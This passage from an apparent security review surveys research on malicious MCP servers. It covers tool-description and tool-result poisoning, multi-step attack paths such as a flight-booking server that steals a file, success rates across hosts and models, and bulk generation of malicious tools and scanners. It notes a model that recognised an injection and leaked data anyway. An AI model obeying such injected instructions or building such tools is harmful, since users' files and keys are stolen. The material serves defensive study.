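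Microsoft says it observed these techniques in 2026 but names no affected organization, so the example is best read as an illustration. Microsoft also sells the products it recommends for each step. Individual users have free alternatives. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) presents one, a program that sits between any host and server, stores the tool descriptions the user first accepted and can scan them for injected instructions.

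### What hosts changed

Invariant Labs asked host developers to show users the full tool descriptions, detect later changes to them and control the flow of data between servers. Seven months later, in November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues examined seven hosts. Five accepted tool descriptions without any check for suspicious content, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, had partial checks. The MCP specification didn't require hosts to check the descriptions.

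Huang, Huang and colleagues repeated the calculator attack almost unchanged. Cursor's agent still read both files and passed on their contents without a warning. Cline recognized the injected instructions and explained the danger to the user. Claude Desktop and Continue also refused to read the files. The researchers attribute all three refusals more to the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, than to the hosts, so this protection could disappear if the user switched models.

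Their comparison is less controlled than they suggest. They write that they used the same model in every host except Gemini CLI, but they list Cursor as running several models on its default setting and Langflow as running an older Claude model. Some of the difference between Cursor and the others may therefore come from the models. Cursor and Cline also failed the test of downloading and running an outside script, but they were following an explicit instruction, which is a less serious failure than obeying a hidden one.

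Even the better hosts had flawed approval dialogs. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every input to a tool, but the user had to scroll sideways to read long ones, so a stolen key could be out of view. Putting each input on its own line and wrapping the text would be a simple fix.

Cursor's dialog showed tool inputs at some point before July 2026, but an update then removed them. In *Execute_sql not showing SQL code for review*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, a user complained of having to approve database commands without seeing them. The reply called this a known and unintended regression. In another thread, *Reading content of mcp tool calls*, the reply confirmed that users couldn't review a tool's input in the interface before allowing or refusing the call. Cursor's users were again approving inputs they couldn't see, more than a year after Invariant Labs had shown that a login key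 could be sent out through an input the dialog hid.

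## How often do these attacks succeed?

Malicious code in a local server has worked in almost every test, whichever model the host used. Results for injected text vary much more. It often succeeded in more than half of trials against models from 2024 and 2025, but three Claude models followed it in fewer than 2% of tests in a large study from July 2026. Studies usually report the attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack achieves its aim. Each study uses its own attacks and criteria for success, so rates are hard to compare across studies.

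### One server for each category

Zhao and colleagues installed their twelve demonstration servers locally and tested them one at a time. The hosts were Claude Desktop, Cursor and a simple host they built with the open-source framework fast-agent. They tested ten combinations of these hosts and five models (GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They ran each attack 15 times per combination, each time in a new conversation. They counted a trial as a success if the server achieved its intended effect without the host or the model stopping it.

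| Category | Average success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A2, A3, A5, A8, A11: launch settings, start-up code and hidden code | 100% | Always 100% |
| A6: tool output | 100% | Always 100% |
| A1: server metadata | 94% | 66.7% to 100% |
| A4: tool metadata | 89.3% | 0% to 100% |
| A9: resource output | 67.8% | 0% to 100% |
| A7: resource metadata (separate test) | 66.7% | 13.3% to 100% |
| A12: prompt output | Unclear | 0% to 100% |
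| A10: prompt metadata | No rate | No rate |

The results for resource and template attacks (A8, A9, A11 and A12) come from six combinations, none of which included Cursor. The paper reports an average of 46.7% for A12, but the six results it lists average 61.1%. It isn't clear which is wrong, so the table gives only the range.

The perfect scores for code and launch settings are unsurprising, since the hosts checked neither.

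A6 is the only text-based attack that never failed. The hosts passed tool results to the model unfiltered, and every model relayed the malicious content to the user. The attack counted as a success if the model merely repeated the content, even if it took no other action.

The researchers tested A7 separately because none of the three hosts let the model choose resources. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the malicious resource every time, Claude Sonnet 4 in 66.7% of trials and Claude Opus 4 in 53.3%. OpenAI's o3 picked it in only 13.3%. It usually chose no resource and said it doubted the resource was authentic. A10 has no success rate because it deceives the user, and the researchers did not test it on people.

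### How the host changes the result

Success rates for the same model could vary widely between hosts. GPT-4o followed the poisoned tool description (A4) in all 15 trials on fast-agent and in none on Cursor. The main cause was the system prompt. Fast-agent's default prompt describes the model only as a helpful AI agent. When Zhao and colleagues replaced it with Cursor's, the success rate on fast-agent fell from 100% to 6.7% (one trial in 15).

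However, Cursor's prompt did not protect the other models. The same attack on Cursor succeeded every time with Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, and in 93.3% of trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A host's developers therefore can't assume that a prompt that works with one model will work with another, and users who switch models may unknowingly lose protection.

Success rates also depend on how the host packages outside text. Claude Desktop passes resources and prompt templates to the model as text files, whereas fast-agent puts their contents directly into the user's message. With Claude Sonnet 4, the resource attack (A9) succeeded in 100% of trials on Claude Desktop and 13.3% on fast-agent. The template attack (A12) succeeded in 93.3% of trials on Claude Desktop and none on fast-agent. These results are surprising because text in the user's message looks more like an instruction from the user. Further experiments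 confirmed that packaging changes how a model interprets injected instructions, but they did not establish why.

Success again depends on the model. On fast-agent, o3 always resisted the resource attack but always followed the malicious template. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the malicious resource in 93.3% of trials and never followed the template. GPT-4o followed both every time. Models trained to reason at length before answering were not consistently safer.

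A single result from 15 trials is imprecise. An attack that fails all 15 times could still have a true success rate of nearly 20%. The differences between hosts are far larger than that, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Combining text with code

These tests treated each part of a server separately, while Huang and colleagues tested combinations of parts. They used their influence paths, which trace an attack from the tampered parts through the model to the harm. The harm can occur in a tool's code, in the code behind a resource, or through one of the host's built-in tools.

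In the path they number P3, one tool's description influences the input that the model gives to another tool. For example, a travel server could steal a private file like this:

1. The server offers one tool for finding flights and another for booking them. The description of the search tool tells the model to include the location of a certain file when it makes a booking.
2. The user asks for a flight.
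3. The model calls the booking tool and includes the file's location in the input.
4. The booking tool's code recognizes the location, opens the file and sends its contents to the attacker.

The attack path therefore runs from the search tool's description to the model, which then writes the input for the booking tool's code. The description mentions a file but contains no instruction to steal anything, and the code does nothing unusual until it receives the right input. In P1, by contrast, the server's own code plays no part, so the description has to get the model to do everything with the host's built-in tools.

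The researchers built 114 servers, one for each combination of 19 paths and six goals: stealing data, opening a reverse shell, downloading and running a program, encrypting files for ransom, sabotage, and installing a backdoor. Each server also had a normal function, such as booking flights or scheduling meetings. The researchers tested each server five times on each of seven setups: Cursor with Gemini 3.0, DeepSeek 3.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Desktop with the two Sonnet models. In each trial, the tester typed an ordinary request, such as one for a flight from Beijing to Shanghai, and then left the agent to work.

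| Path | How the attack works | Cursor | Claude Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | A tool's description leads the model to misuse the host's built-in tools | 40.0% to 66.7% | 0% |
| P8 | A tool's result leads the model to misuse the host's built-in tools | 3.3% to 63.3% | 0% |
| P3 | A tool's description leads the model to trigger harmful code in another tool | 66.7% to 100% | 73.3% to 83.3% |
| P7 | A tool's result leads the model to trigger harmful code in another tool | 80.0% to 100% | 13.3% to 70.0% |
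| P17 to P19 | Harmful code or a harmful launch command does everything | 100% | 100% |

Adding code made the text much more effective. Huang and colleagues attribute this to splitting the attack, so that no part the model sees looks malicious enough to refuse. P3 succeeded in 66.7% to 100% of trials across configurations. P7 stayed within that range on Cursor, but on Claude Desktop it succeeded in 13.3% of trials with Sonnet 4 and 70.0% with Sonnet 4.5. Huang and colleagues incorrectly give the 66.7% to 100% range for both P3 and P7 across all configurations.

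The averages also don't show that the combination sometimes did worse than the description alone. When the goal was to steal data, the description alone (P1) succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 on Cursor in all five trials, and the combination (P3) succeeded in none. Against Gemini 3.0, P1 succeeded in 80% of trials and P3 in 40%. The combination did at least as well as the description alone against the other three models.

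A local attacker also has little need for such a combination, because hidden code alone worked every time.

Some of the difference between P1 and P3 may come from where the harm occurs rather than from how the attack is divided. No attack through built-in tools succeeded on Claude Desktop. The paper attributes this to the host's security mechanisms but does not say which one stopped the attacks, so a lack of suitable built-in tools could also explain the result.

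### Where the text appears, and what it asks for

Attacks usually succeeded less often when the malicious instruction was in a tool's result than when it was in the tool's description. On Cursor, moving the instruction from the description (P1) to the result (P8) reduced the success rate from 40.0% to 3.3% with GPT-5 and from 46.7% to 16.7% with Sonnet 4.5. The rate fell only slightly with Gemini 3.0 and Sonnet 4, and rose slightly with DeepSeek 3.1.

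Huang and colleagues suggest that a model has to rely on descriptions to learn what its tools do, but can treat their results as outside data. It made little difference whether the text was in a tool's description or its input format.

These figures put the perfect score for A6 in context. A model that always passes on a misleading tool result may still refuse when a tool result tells it to run a command.

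The models also handled results differently. GPT-5 was good at ignoring instructions buried in long web pages. DeepSeek 3.1 ignored an injected instruction when the result also contained the information the user wanted, but tended to trust results that contained only the instruction. Testing DeepSeek with just one of these two formats would have made it seem either more or less vulnerable than it is.

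The attacker's goal mattered at least as much. With Sonnet 4.5 on Cursor, a poisoned description got the model to leak data in all five trials and to encrypt the user's files in all five, but never to open a reverse shell. The 46.7% average for P1 therefore combines some goals that succeeded every time with others that never did.

A newer model was not always safer either. On Cursor, Sonnet 4.5 resisted attacks through built-in tools better than Sonnet 4 did. But on Claude Desktop, attacks through path P7 succeeded more than five times as often against Sonnet 4.5 as against Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.5 was also more vulnerable on two other paths that began with a tool's result or passed through one, so the problem was not limited to one group of servers.

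### Longer chains

An attack can also take several rounds, with each tool result leading the model to the next step. The researchers extended three attack paths from two rounds of model reasoning to three, adding a tool call to each. They tested the longer versions on Cursor with all five models, using both data theft and sabotage attacks. The average success rate fell from 68.7% to 58.0%.

Longer chains reduced the success rate most for a path that ended in one of the host's built-in tools, from 34% to 16%. The other two paths ended in the server's own code, and their rates fell by six and eight percentage points. At every extra step, the model can refuse or do something the attacker did not plan. The longer chain succeeded more often than the short one in only one of 30 comparisons.

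The overall size of the fall is less certain. For one of the three paths, the comparison gives an average of 88% for data theft before the extension, but the paper's detailed results for that path average 48%. With the lower figure, the starting average would be 62%, and the extra round would have reduced it by only four percentage points. It is still reasonable to think that attackers gain nothing from making a chain longer than necessary.

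### Newer models resist more injected text

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models in July 2026. The researchers planted a secret in a folder and connected each agent to a malicious server and an honest one with tools for files and web requests. The user's request was harmless, but in most scenarios the malicious server's tool description contained instructions for the model to read the secret and send it to an address the researchers controlled.

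They ran 45 scenarios with each model in 12 software set-ups. Eleven set-ups used agent frameworks, which are code libraries for building agents, and one connected to the model without a framework. Excluding errors and unsupported combinations left 9,215 results, and the attack succeeded in 22.9% of them.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
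| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Within the Claude family, the failure rate fell sharply, from 14.5% of scenarios for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9% for Sonnet 5. The comparison is fairly clean because the models faced the same scenarios. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Sonnet 5 was less dependable than its failure rate suggests, because in four of its ten failures it identified the prompt injection in its answer and then sent the data anyway. A host that relied on these warnings would have had to stop the agent as soon as one appeared.

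Other developers did not make the same progress. Attacks succeeded about twice as often against Mistral Large 3 as against Mistral Large 2, and about 12 times as often against DeepSeek-V3.2 as against the older DeepSeek-R1. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each developer invests in training models to resist such attacks, though they say differences in how models process text could also contribute. A low success rate may also mean that a model uses tools too poorly to carry out an attack, even when it doesn't recognize the attack.

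*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that more capable models were often easier to exploit in MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark with 1,348 poisoned cases based on 45 real servers. A model that follows complicated instructions well will also follow an attacker's instructions well, unless its training teaches it to tell them apart from the user's.

The choice of framework made surprisingly little difference. Nine of the 12 set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none deliberately checked tool descriptions. The exceptions had incidental causes:

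- **Pydantic AI** had a rate of 16.6% because it rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios before the model saw them.
- **AG2** had a rate of 4.6% because its software rarely completed the outgoing call, although the models still asked for it.
- **smolagents** had the highest rate, 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as program code, which seems to make injected text more effective.

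This does not contradict the strong host effects that Zhao and colleagues found. Shaikh and Montaruli gave every model the same system prompt, and the system prompt accounted for the difference between Cursor and fast-agent with GPT-4o. A finished host includes a system prompt, approval dialogs and its own way of packaging text, while a framework leaves many of these choices to the developer. The pooled averages also hide differences for individual models. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar set-ups.

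### What counts as success

The 22.9% figure includes attacks with three levels of evidence. The researchers confirmed that the secret reached their address in 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks. In another 487, the address received a request without the secret. They counted the remaining 1,371 based on the agent's tool calls, such as reading the planted file or passing the attacker's address to a tool.

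Confirmed theft therefore occurred in 2.8% of all valid tests. This understates the danger, because in 1,067 of the unconfirmed cases the agent called a tool on the malicious server. That server was a dummy that only recorded the call, but a real attacker's server would have received whatever the call contained.

Definitions like these explain part of the gap between studies. Two of the studies tested Sonnet 4.5. Huang and colleagues found that poisoned descriptions alone succeeded against it in 46.7% of trials on Cursor and in none on Claude Desktop, while Shaikh and Montaruli measured a 14.5% success rate across their scenarios. The model's name was the same each time, so the differences came mostly from the hosts and the attacks. If a 2026 study reports a lower rate than a different study did in 2025, better models may therefore not explain the whole decline.

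The gap is even larger for GPT-5.5. Attacks on it succeeded 12.4% of the time in the July 2026 tests, but 67.5% of the time in *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026). *COPEX* tested nine models on 25 types of attack, with five variants of each type and three runs per variant. The average success rate was 64.4%, with individual models ranging from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3.

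Besides poisoned tool descriptions, *COPEX* includes attacks by users, flaws in the client and interference with the network, some of which a malicious server could not cause. It also counts a wider range of outcomes, such as a server returning more data than the task requires. The 11 attack types that enter through a server or its tools averaged 62.5%, still far above 22.9%.

The scoring method made a smaller difference. For 15 of the attack types, a language model judged whether the attack had succeeded. A second model scored the same trials and gave the same verdict in 84.2% of them. In a separate comparison of six attacks, the average success rate was 76.7% when scored by automatic checks for specific events and 83.3% when scored by a language model. Differences of a few points between models in this benchmark therefore mean little, but the gap between Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 is too wide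 for the scoring method to explain.

Birhan and colleagues also had the models review their progress before each action. The average success rate across six attacks fell only from 85.0% to 81.7%. When they repeated the experiment four times, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved consistently. More deliberation, at least in this form, is therefore a weak defence.

### Attacks that a better model cannot prevent

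The benchmark's most useful contribution is to distinguish what is in the model's input from what isn't. At each step, the input consists of the host's system prompt, the user's task, the definitions of the available tools and the results returned so far. Birhan and colleagues call this the model's observation boundary. A model can resist an attack only if at least part of it appears in this input.

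In one example, a malicious server reports that a task has succeeded while opening a reverse shell. The model gives the user a normal answer based on that report, and the attack is visible only in the record of what the software did.

| Attack | What the model could notice | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool description changes the user's input | The description | 0% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
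| A tool result contains a malicious payload | The result | 20.0% | 46.7% | 100% |
| A tool changes its behaviour after gaining trust | Signs of the change in later results | 0% | 53.3% | 86.7% |
| A look-alike server poses as a trusted one | The name, but not who published it | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| An attacker redirects the connection to another server | Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The success of the first three attacks depended heavily on the model. The last attack, a form of DNS rebinding, succeeded against all nine models because the redirection happens in the network connection, so it would be unfair to count this as a weakness of the models.

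The look-alike server is a less obvious case. The model can see the server's name, but even a very cautious model can't check who published the server unless the host provides that information. Training could make the model more suspicious, but a model that distrusted every unfamiliar server would be of little use.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found a similar division in WebMCP, a related standard that lets web pages offer tools to an agent. It tested two older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Two attacks that needed little more than the presence of a malicious tool had average success rates of 100% against the older models, and 94% and 100% respectively against the newer ones. Attacks that depended on persuasive tool descriptions were mostly less effective against the newer models, with the success rate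 of one falling from 35% to 17%.

Better models have reduced only the threat from attacks that reach them as text, and six of the eight known campaigns did not depend on such attacks.

### From test rates to real attacks

These rates apply only after a malicious server is connected. In the Huang study, nobody intervened after the first request, so the attacks counted as successful may include some that an attentive user would have stopped at an approval dialog.

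The attacks in the same study are not typical of what criminals publish, because one researcher designed each server and another checked whether a different technique would work better. An ordinary attacker might succeed less often, but a determined one might do better, because the test servers were fixed and made to work across many hosts and models, whereas an attacker could keep adjusting a server until it worked on one popular host. Shaikh and Montaruli cite an automated method for writing poisoned descriptions that reached a success rate of 84.2%.

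The small number of trials is also a weakness, especially for individual servers. With five trials per server, each success changes the rate by 20 percentage points, and a server that succeeds all five times could have a true rate of only about 55%. The averages across six goals are steadier, but each covers only six servers, too few to represent every way of attacking along that path.

Most tests also use a simpler setup than many people have. Zhao and colleagues connected one server at a time, and Huang and colleagues excluded attacks that involve several servers. A real host may connect to a dozen, including some that read email or files. Earlier studies cited in *MCP-DPT* found that agents became less safe as tasks grew longer and involved more interactions with servers. This is compatible with longer attack chains succeeding less often, because a chain fails if any step fails, whereas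 a long task gives a malicious server many separate chances to attack.

Even a very low success rate offers limited reassurance if the same attack keeps working. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole experiment twice and got the same verdict in 93.5% of cases, so most failures seem to depend on the scenario rather than on chance. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in only eight of 530 tests, but an attacker who found one of those eight scenarios by testing in advance could use it against many people who run the same model in a similar set-up.

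## How cheaply can malicious servers be produced in bulk?

An attacker can produce malicious servers for almost nothing. Language models have written working malicious tools for one to three cents each, and anyone who has the parts can combine them into a huge number of servers. Getting people to install the servers is harder and probably costs much more.

### A generator that combines ready-made parts

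Zhao and colleagues built a generator that assembles complete servers from parts written in advance. It uses these pools:

| Part | Malicious versions | Harmless versions |
|---|---|---|
| Launch commands | 5 | None listed |
| Initialization code | 7 | None listed |
| Tools | 10 | 30 |
| Resources | 10 | 10 |
| Prompt templates | 5 | 5 |

The harmless parts make the servers look different from one another. Each finished server is a folder with runnable code and a configuration file. The researchers made 120 servers, ten for each of their twelve categories, and ran two scanners on them. Both scanners missed many of the servers. The researchers did not report how often the generated servers' attacks succeed.

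The 120 servers are less varied than they might appear, because the pools contain only 37 malicious parts. For example, 30 servers attack through prompt templates (A10 to A12), but there are only five malicious templates, so each one probably appears in about six servers. Whether a scanner recognises a single template could therefore determine its result on several servers.

### Where the figure of a million comes from

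Zhao and colleagues calculate that ten tools and ten resources are enough for up to 1,046,529 different servers. A server can include or leave out each of the ten tools, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 possible selections. One of these is empty, leaving 1,023. The ten resources also give 1,023 selections, and any selection of tools can go with any selection of resources:

(2^10 − 1)^2 = 1,023 × 1,023 = 1,046,529

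The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out servers that have only tools or only resources, which MCP also allows. Including them would add another 2,046.

However, these million servers contain only twenty different parts. Each tool appears in 512 of the 1,023 selections, so a detector that recognises just one tool would catch half the servers. A detector that recognises five of the ten tools would catch 97%, because only 31 selections contain none of the five.

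It would make more sense for an attacker to put one malicious tool in each server and vary the harmless ones around it than to use several malicious tools, since each gives a detector another chance to flag the server. The generator's 30 harmless tools can be combined in 2^30 ways, so a single malicious tool could appear in more than a billion different servers. All of them would carry the same attack, so a detector that recognised the malicious tool would catch every one.

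Huang and colleagues wrote their 114 malicious servers by hand, but this much smaller collection contains more different attacks than the million combinations do.

### When a new combination evades a detector

Recombination defeats a detector that compares whole files or packages with a list of known malicious ones. Such a detector typically stores a fingerprint of each known file, and any change to the file changes its fingerprint. An attacker can therefore also evade the detector by changing a single character, without using a generator.

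A detector can still catch recombined servers if it looks for something they share, such as a function, a suspicious launch command or the address that receives stolen data. Real attackers reuse these things too. For example, mcp-runcommand-server used the same address as related packages on PyPI. Similarly, a security program that recognises FakeGit's malware can catch it without a list of every repository that spread it.

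Recognising parts works less well if the attacker can also produce new parts cheaply. Language models now make this possible.

### Malicious tools written by language models

In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had language models write malicious tools. They chose 13 harmful behaviours, such as sending files to an outside address, misusing access keys, deleting database records and encrypting files. An automatic check ran each tool and accepted it only if it did the intended harm and its code differed enough from that of earlier tools. The model generated tools until one passed.

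Every model they tested eventually succeeded at all 13 behaviours. For the commercial models, they give the average cost of one successful tool:

| Model | Cost per tool |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $0.013 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $0.016 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.033 |

The researchers' main collection has 1,300 tools, 100 for each behaviour. At these prices, a collection of that size would cost between $17 and $43. By default, the researchers used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

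The automatic check contributed a lot to this success. Without it, between 2% and 100% of the tools worked, depending on the model and the behaviour.

Safety training made little difference. Three open-weight models averaged 2.9 attempts per accepted tool with their safety training intact, and 2.5 after someone had removed or weakened it. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers worded the request differently for the safety-trained versions. Much of the code is also ordinary out of context. Programmers routinely delete files and add database records, and a model that refused to help with this would be of little use to them.

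The prices were low partly because the tasks were simple. For example, a tool passed if it deleted a particular test file or kept the processor busy for more than five seconds. A real attacker would also need a useful server around the tool, convincing documentation and somewhere to receive stolen data.

Hu and colleagues partly met the first of these needs by inserting their malicious functions into 5,727 real tools from public marketplaces. They ran a sample of 130, and all of them did their normal job while causing the intended harm. This collection again reuses parts. Each behaviour has about 440 infected tools but only 100 malicious functions, so each function appears four or five times.

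The functions vary much more than Zhao and colleagues' parts. Hu and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of code structures two tools share by the number found in either one, ignoring variable names. Scores range from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical structure). Tools with the same harmful behaviour averaged about 0.16. A detector that had stored the code of one file-stealing tool might therefore miss the next, although both send the user's file to an outside address.

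A detector can look for that behaviour instead of the code. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a much larger collection in *ShieldNet*. They used a coding agent to insert 29 kinds of attack into tools from 139 real servers, without changing the tools' names, descriptions or results. This produced 24,756 infected tools. They kept a tool only if an agent called it and the network traffic confirmed that the attack had run.

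Their detector, which examines network traffic, worked almost as well on types of server it had not been trained on, so putting a known attack into an unfamiliar server did not hide the attack. The detector was somewhat less accurate on three kinds of attack that were absent from its training.

| Study | How the researchers made the malicious code | What they made | How varied the attacks are |
|---|---|---|---|
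| Zhao and colleagues | Combined parts written in advance | 120 servers | 37 malicious parts |
| Huang and colleagues | Wrote each server by hand | 114 servers | 19 attack paths with six goals each |
| Hu and colleagues | Had language models write tools | 1,300 tools, and 5,727 infected real tools | 13 behaviours, with 100 versions of each |
| Yuan and colleagues | Had a coding agent infect real tools | 24,756 infected tools | 29 kinds of attack |

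Attackers can also automate attacks on the model. He, Li and colleagues (2026) built AutoMalTool, which generates tools that steer an agent toward actions the user did not ask for. Earlier tests of tool poisoning were mostly small demonstrations.

### Getting a server installed

Hu and colleagues list three conditions for a successful attack: a user installs the tool, the agent chooses to call it, and the tool's code does harm. Their system deals only with the third.

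*Attractive Metadata Attack* automatically refines a tool's name and description until agents choose it. The attack succeeded in 81% to 95% of tests across ten simulated scenarios. It doesn't help an attacker whose tool nobody has installed, but coding agents increasingly choose servers as well as tools, and similar text might influence that choice.

The first condition is the hardest to meet in bulk. Listing a server is usually easy, as OX Security's trial showed, but the marketplace MCP.so already has more than 20,000 entries, and a new one with no users or reputation is easy to overlook. A thousand similar servers from one attacker would also compete with one another for the same users.

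Attackers work to make their projects look popular and trustworthy. MIOU relied on batches of accounts and automated code changes, and FakeGit spread its roughly 7,600 repositories over almost as many profiles. This was probably a precaution, since a platform that bans an account can remove everything the account has published.

Spreading a malicious server can take time as well as money. The attackers behind the Oura clone spent about a month preparing to spread one. Hu and colleagues' prices don't include this work, and there seems to be no reliable public estimate of what it costs to get a server installed.

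Promoting servers in bulk can also expose an attack. The Deadbugz attacker's burst of pull requests took little effort, but it drew attention to the server, and project maintainers closed most of the requests without accepting them. Creating accounts in batches also leaves evidence, so publishing more copies gives investigators more to link together.

One convincing server may gain an attacker more for the effort than a thousand generated ones. The postmark-mcp attacker needed only a copied project, one added line and a known company's name, so writing the code took little work even without a generator.

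### What bulk production does to reviewers

Reviewers may have to pay for every server they check, even if nobody ever installs it. One of the scanners that Zhao and colleagues tested uses a language model and costs about $0.50 and ten minutes per server. At that rate, scanning would cost:

| Servers to scan | Number | Cost | Time, one scan after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' generated servers | 120 | $60 | 20 hours |
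| Real server repositories collected for *VIPER-MCP* (2026) | 39,884 | About $20,000 | 277 days |
| Every combination of ten tools and ten resources | 1,046,529 | About $523,000 | Almost 20 years |

A marketplace could run many scans at once, so time is less of a problem than it appears from the table. A large company could easily afford $20,000, but a registry run by volunteers might not be able to. Every new version of a server also needs another scan, and at the same price per scan, covering the official registry's 72,606 version records would cost about $36,000.

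Scanning a server costs 15 to 38 times as much as generating one of Hu and colleagues' tools. An attacker could therefore spend at most $33 generating a thousand tools, publish each in its own server, and make a marketplace spend $500 scanning them. Flooding the review queue this way would also delay honest developers.

A reviewer can reduce the scanning work by comparing new submissions with earlier ones and fully scanning only the new parts. For the million combinations, this would mean examining twenty parts instead of a million servers. But it would miss attacks that arise only when two harmless-looking parts work together, as in some of Huang and colleagues' servers. It would also save little work if a language model had written new code for each server.

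Bulk submissions also give an attacker more chances to get past an imperfect scanner. If a scanner catches 90% of malicious servers and an attacker submits twenty, the chance that at least one gets through is 88% (1 − 0.9^20), assuming the results are independent. In practice, servers that share the same malicious part will often all fail or all pass. But Zhao and colleagues found that one scanner's reliance on a language model made its results unstable, so a second, nearly identical server might pass where the first failed. A marketplace can reduce this risk by rechecking everything similar to a server it has rejected and everything else from the same account.

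False alarms may cost more than the scans, because a person has to read each flagged server. When Huang and colleagues ran the same scanner on 1,672 real servers, it flagged 165, but only two were malicious. At that rate, scanning the 39,884 repositories would give reviewers about 3,900 servers to read before any attacker submitted servers in bulk.

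## How much do scanners detect, and why do they miss the rest?

When researchers ran two popular scanners on 120 malicious MCP servers in 2025, one detected four and the other detected a little over half. Scanners are best at detecting harmful code and launch commands, and worst at detecting text that misleads without looking suspicious. They also flag so many harmless servers that a warning is weak evidence of malice.

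### What each scanner reads

AI-Infra-Guard, mcp-scan and Cisco's mcp-scanner come up repeatedly in tests. They read different parts of a server, which explains much of the difference in their results.

mcp-scan mainly reads what a server presents to the host. It finds the servers in the user's settings, connects to each one and checks the tool descriptions for injected instructions. It also looks for risky flows of information between tools. Invariant Labs wrote the program, which now belongs to the security company Snyk and goes by the name Snyk Agent Scan. Snyk gives it a wider job than before: it lists the agents, MCP servers and skills on a machine and scans them for prompt injection, careless handling of sensitive data, and malware hidden in natural language.

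AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, has a language model read a server's source code and configuration files. It checks for nine broad kinds of risk and reports a security level, a score and a list of vulnerabilities.

Cisco's mcp-scanner combines fixed rules, a language model that acts as a judge, and Cisco's own AI Defense service, according to *MCP Scanner*, a profile of the software. Users can run these together or separately. The rules use YARA, a format in which malware analysts describe patterns to search for. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) used a further mode, called behavioural. Despite its name, it doesn't run the code. It traces how data moves through the source code and has a model compare each tool's code with its description. A test of "Cisco's scanner" may therefore cover only some of these methods.

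### The test on 120 malicious servers

Zhao and colleagues ran mcp-scan and AI-Infra-Guard on the 120 servers from their generator, ten for each attack category. They chose these scanners because both were popular and worked in different ways. They counted a detection by AI-Infra-Guard only if its report identified the attack itself, not just an unrelated weakness. For mcp-scan, flagging the server or its tools as dangerous was enough.

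mcp-scan flagged four servers, all with poisoned tool descriptions. Most of the others carried their attack in a part that mcp-scan barely examines. But even among the ten servers built to attack through tool descriptions (A4), it missed at least six.

AI-Infra-Guard did much better:

| Category | Servers found, out of ten |
|---|---|
| A1: server metadata | 0 |
| A2: launch settings | 8 |
| A3: start-up code | 10 |
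| A4: tool metadata | 4 |
| A5: tool code | 7 |
| A6: tool output | 2 |
| A7: resource metadata | 0 |
| A8: resource code | 10 |
| A9: resource output | 7 |
| A10: prompt metadata | 5 |
| A11: prompt code | 10 |
| A12: prompt output | Weak |

It found 45 of the 50 servers that attacked through code or launch settings, but only 18 of the 60 in the A1–A10 categories that work through metadata or output. Zhao and colleagues say it also performed poorly on A12. Their discussion lists A10 among its strengths, but this looks like a slip for A11, since the scanner found only half of the A10 servers.

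AI-Infra-Guard did best against hidden code and malicious launch commands, which is useful because a more resistant model cannot stop those attacks. Its score on A5 may be lower because some attacks in that category don't look like malware, such as a tool that uses sampling to run up the user's bill.

mcp-scan has to launch a local server to scan it, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. Scanning a server like MIOU's could therefore infect the machine, so it is safer to scan unknown servers on an isolated machine that holds nothing of value. AI-Infra-Guard works from the code, but it is slow and expensive, at about ten minutes and $0.50 per scan, and its results were unstable.

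With ten servers per category, a scanner that catches all ten could have a true detection rate of only about 74%, even assuming the ten are independent. These weren't, because the generator drew on just 37 malicious parts. It had five malicious launch commands, for example, so the two servers that AI-Infra-Guard missed in A2 may have used the same command.

AI-Infra-Guard's results also depend on the model behind it. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o, released in 2024, and a newer model might detect more. They tested only two scanners, neither of them Cisco's.

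The test's biggest gap is that it included no harmless servers, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 120 out of 120. Huang and colleagues' scan of 1,672 real servers gives some idea of how often false alarms occur. AI-Infra-Guard flagged 165 of those servers, but only two were malicious. If every flag on a non-malicious server counts as a false alarm, the false-positive rate was just under 10%. Some of the other 163 flagged servers may have had accidental flaws that a user would want to know about.

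These two results allow a rough estimate of how informative a scan is. Suppose that one server in a thousand is malicious, and that AI-Infra-Guard catches 57% of those (its rate across A1 to A11) and wrongly flags 10% of harmless servers. A warning then raises the chance that a server is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 176, while a clean report lowers it to about 1 in 2,100. Most people would want to know more before acting on either result.

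### Scanners flag almost everything

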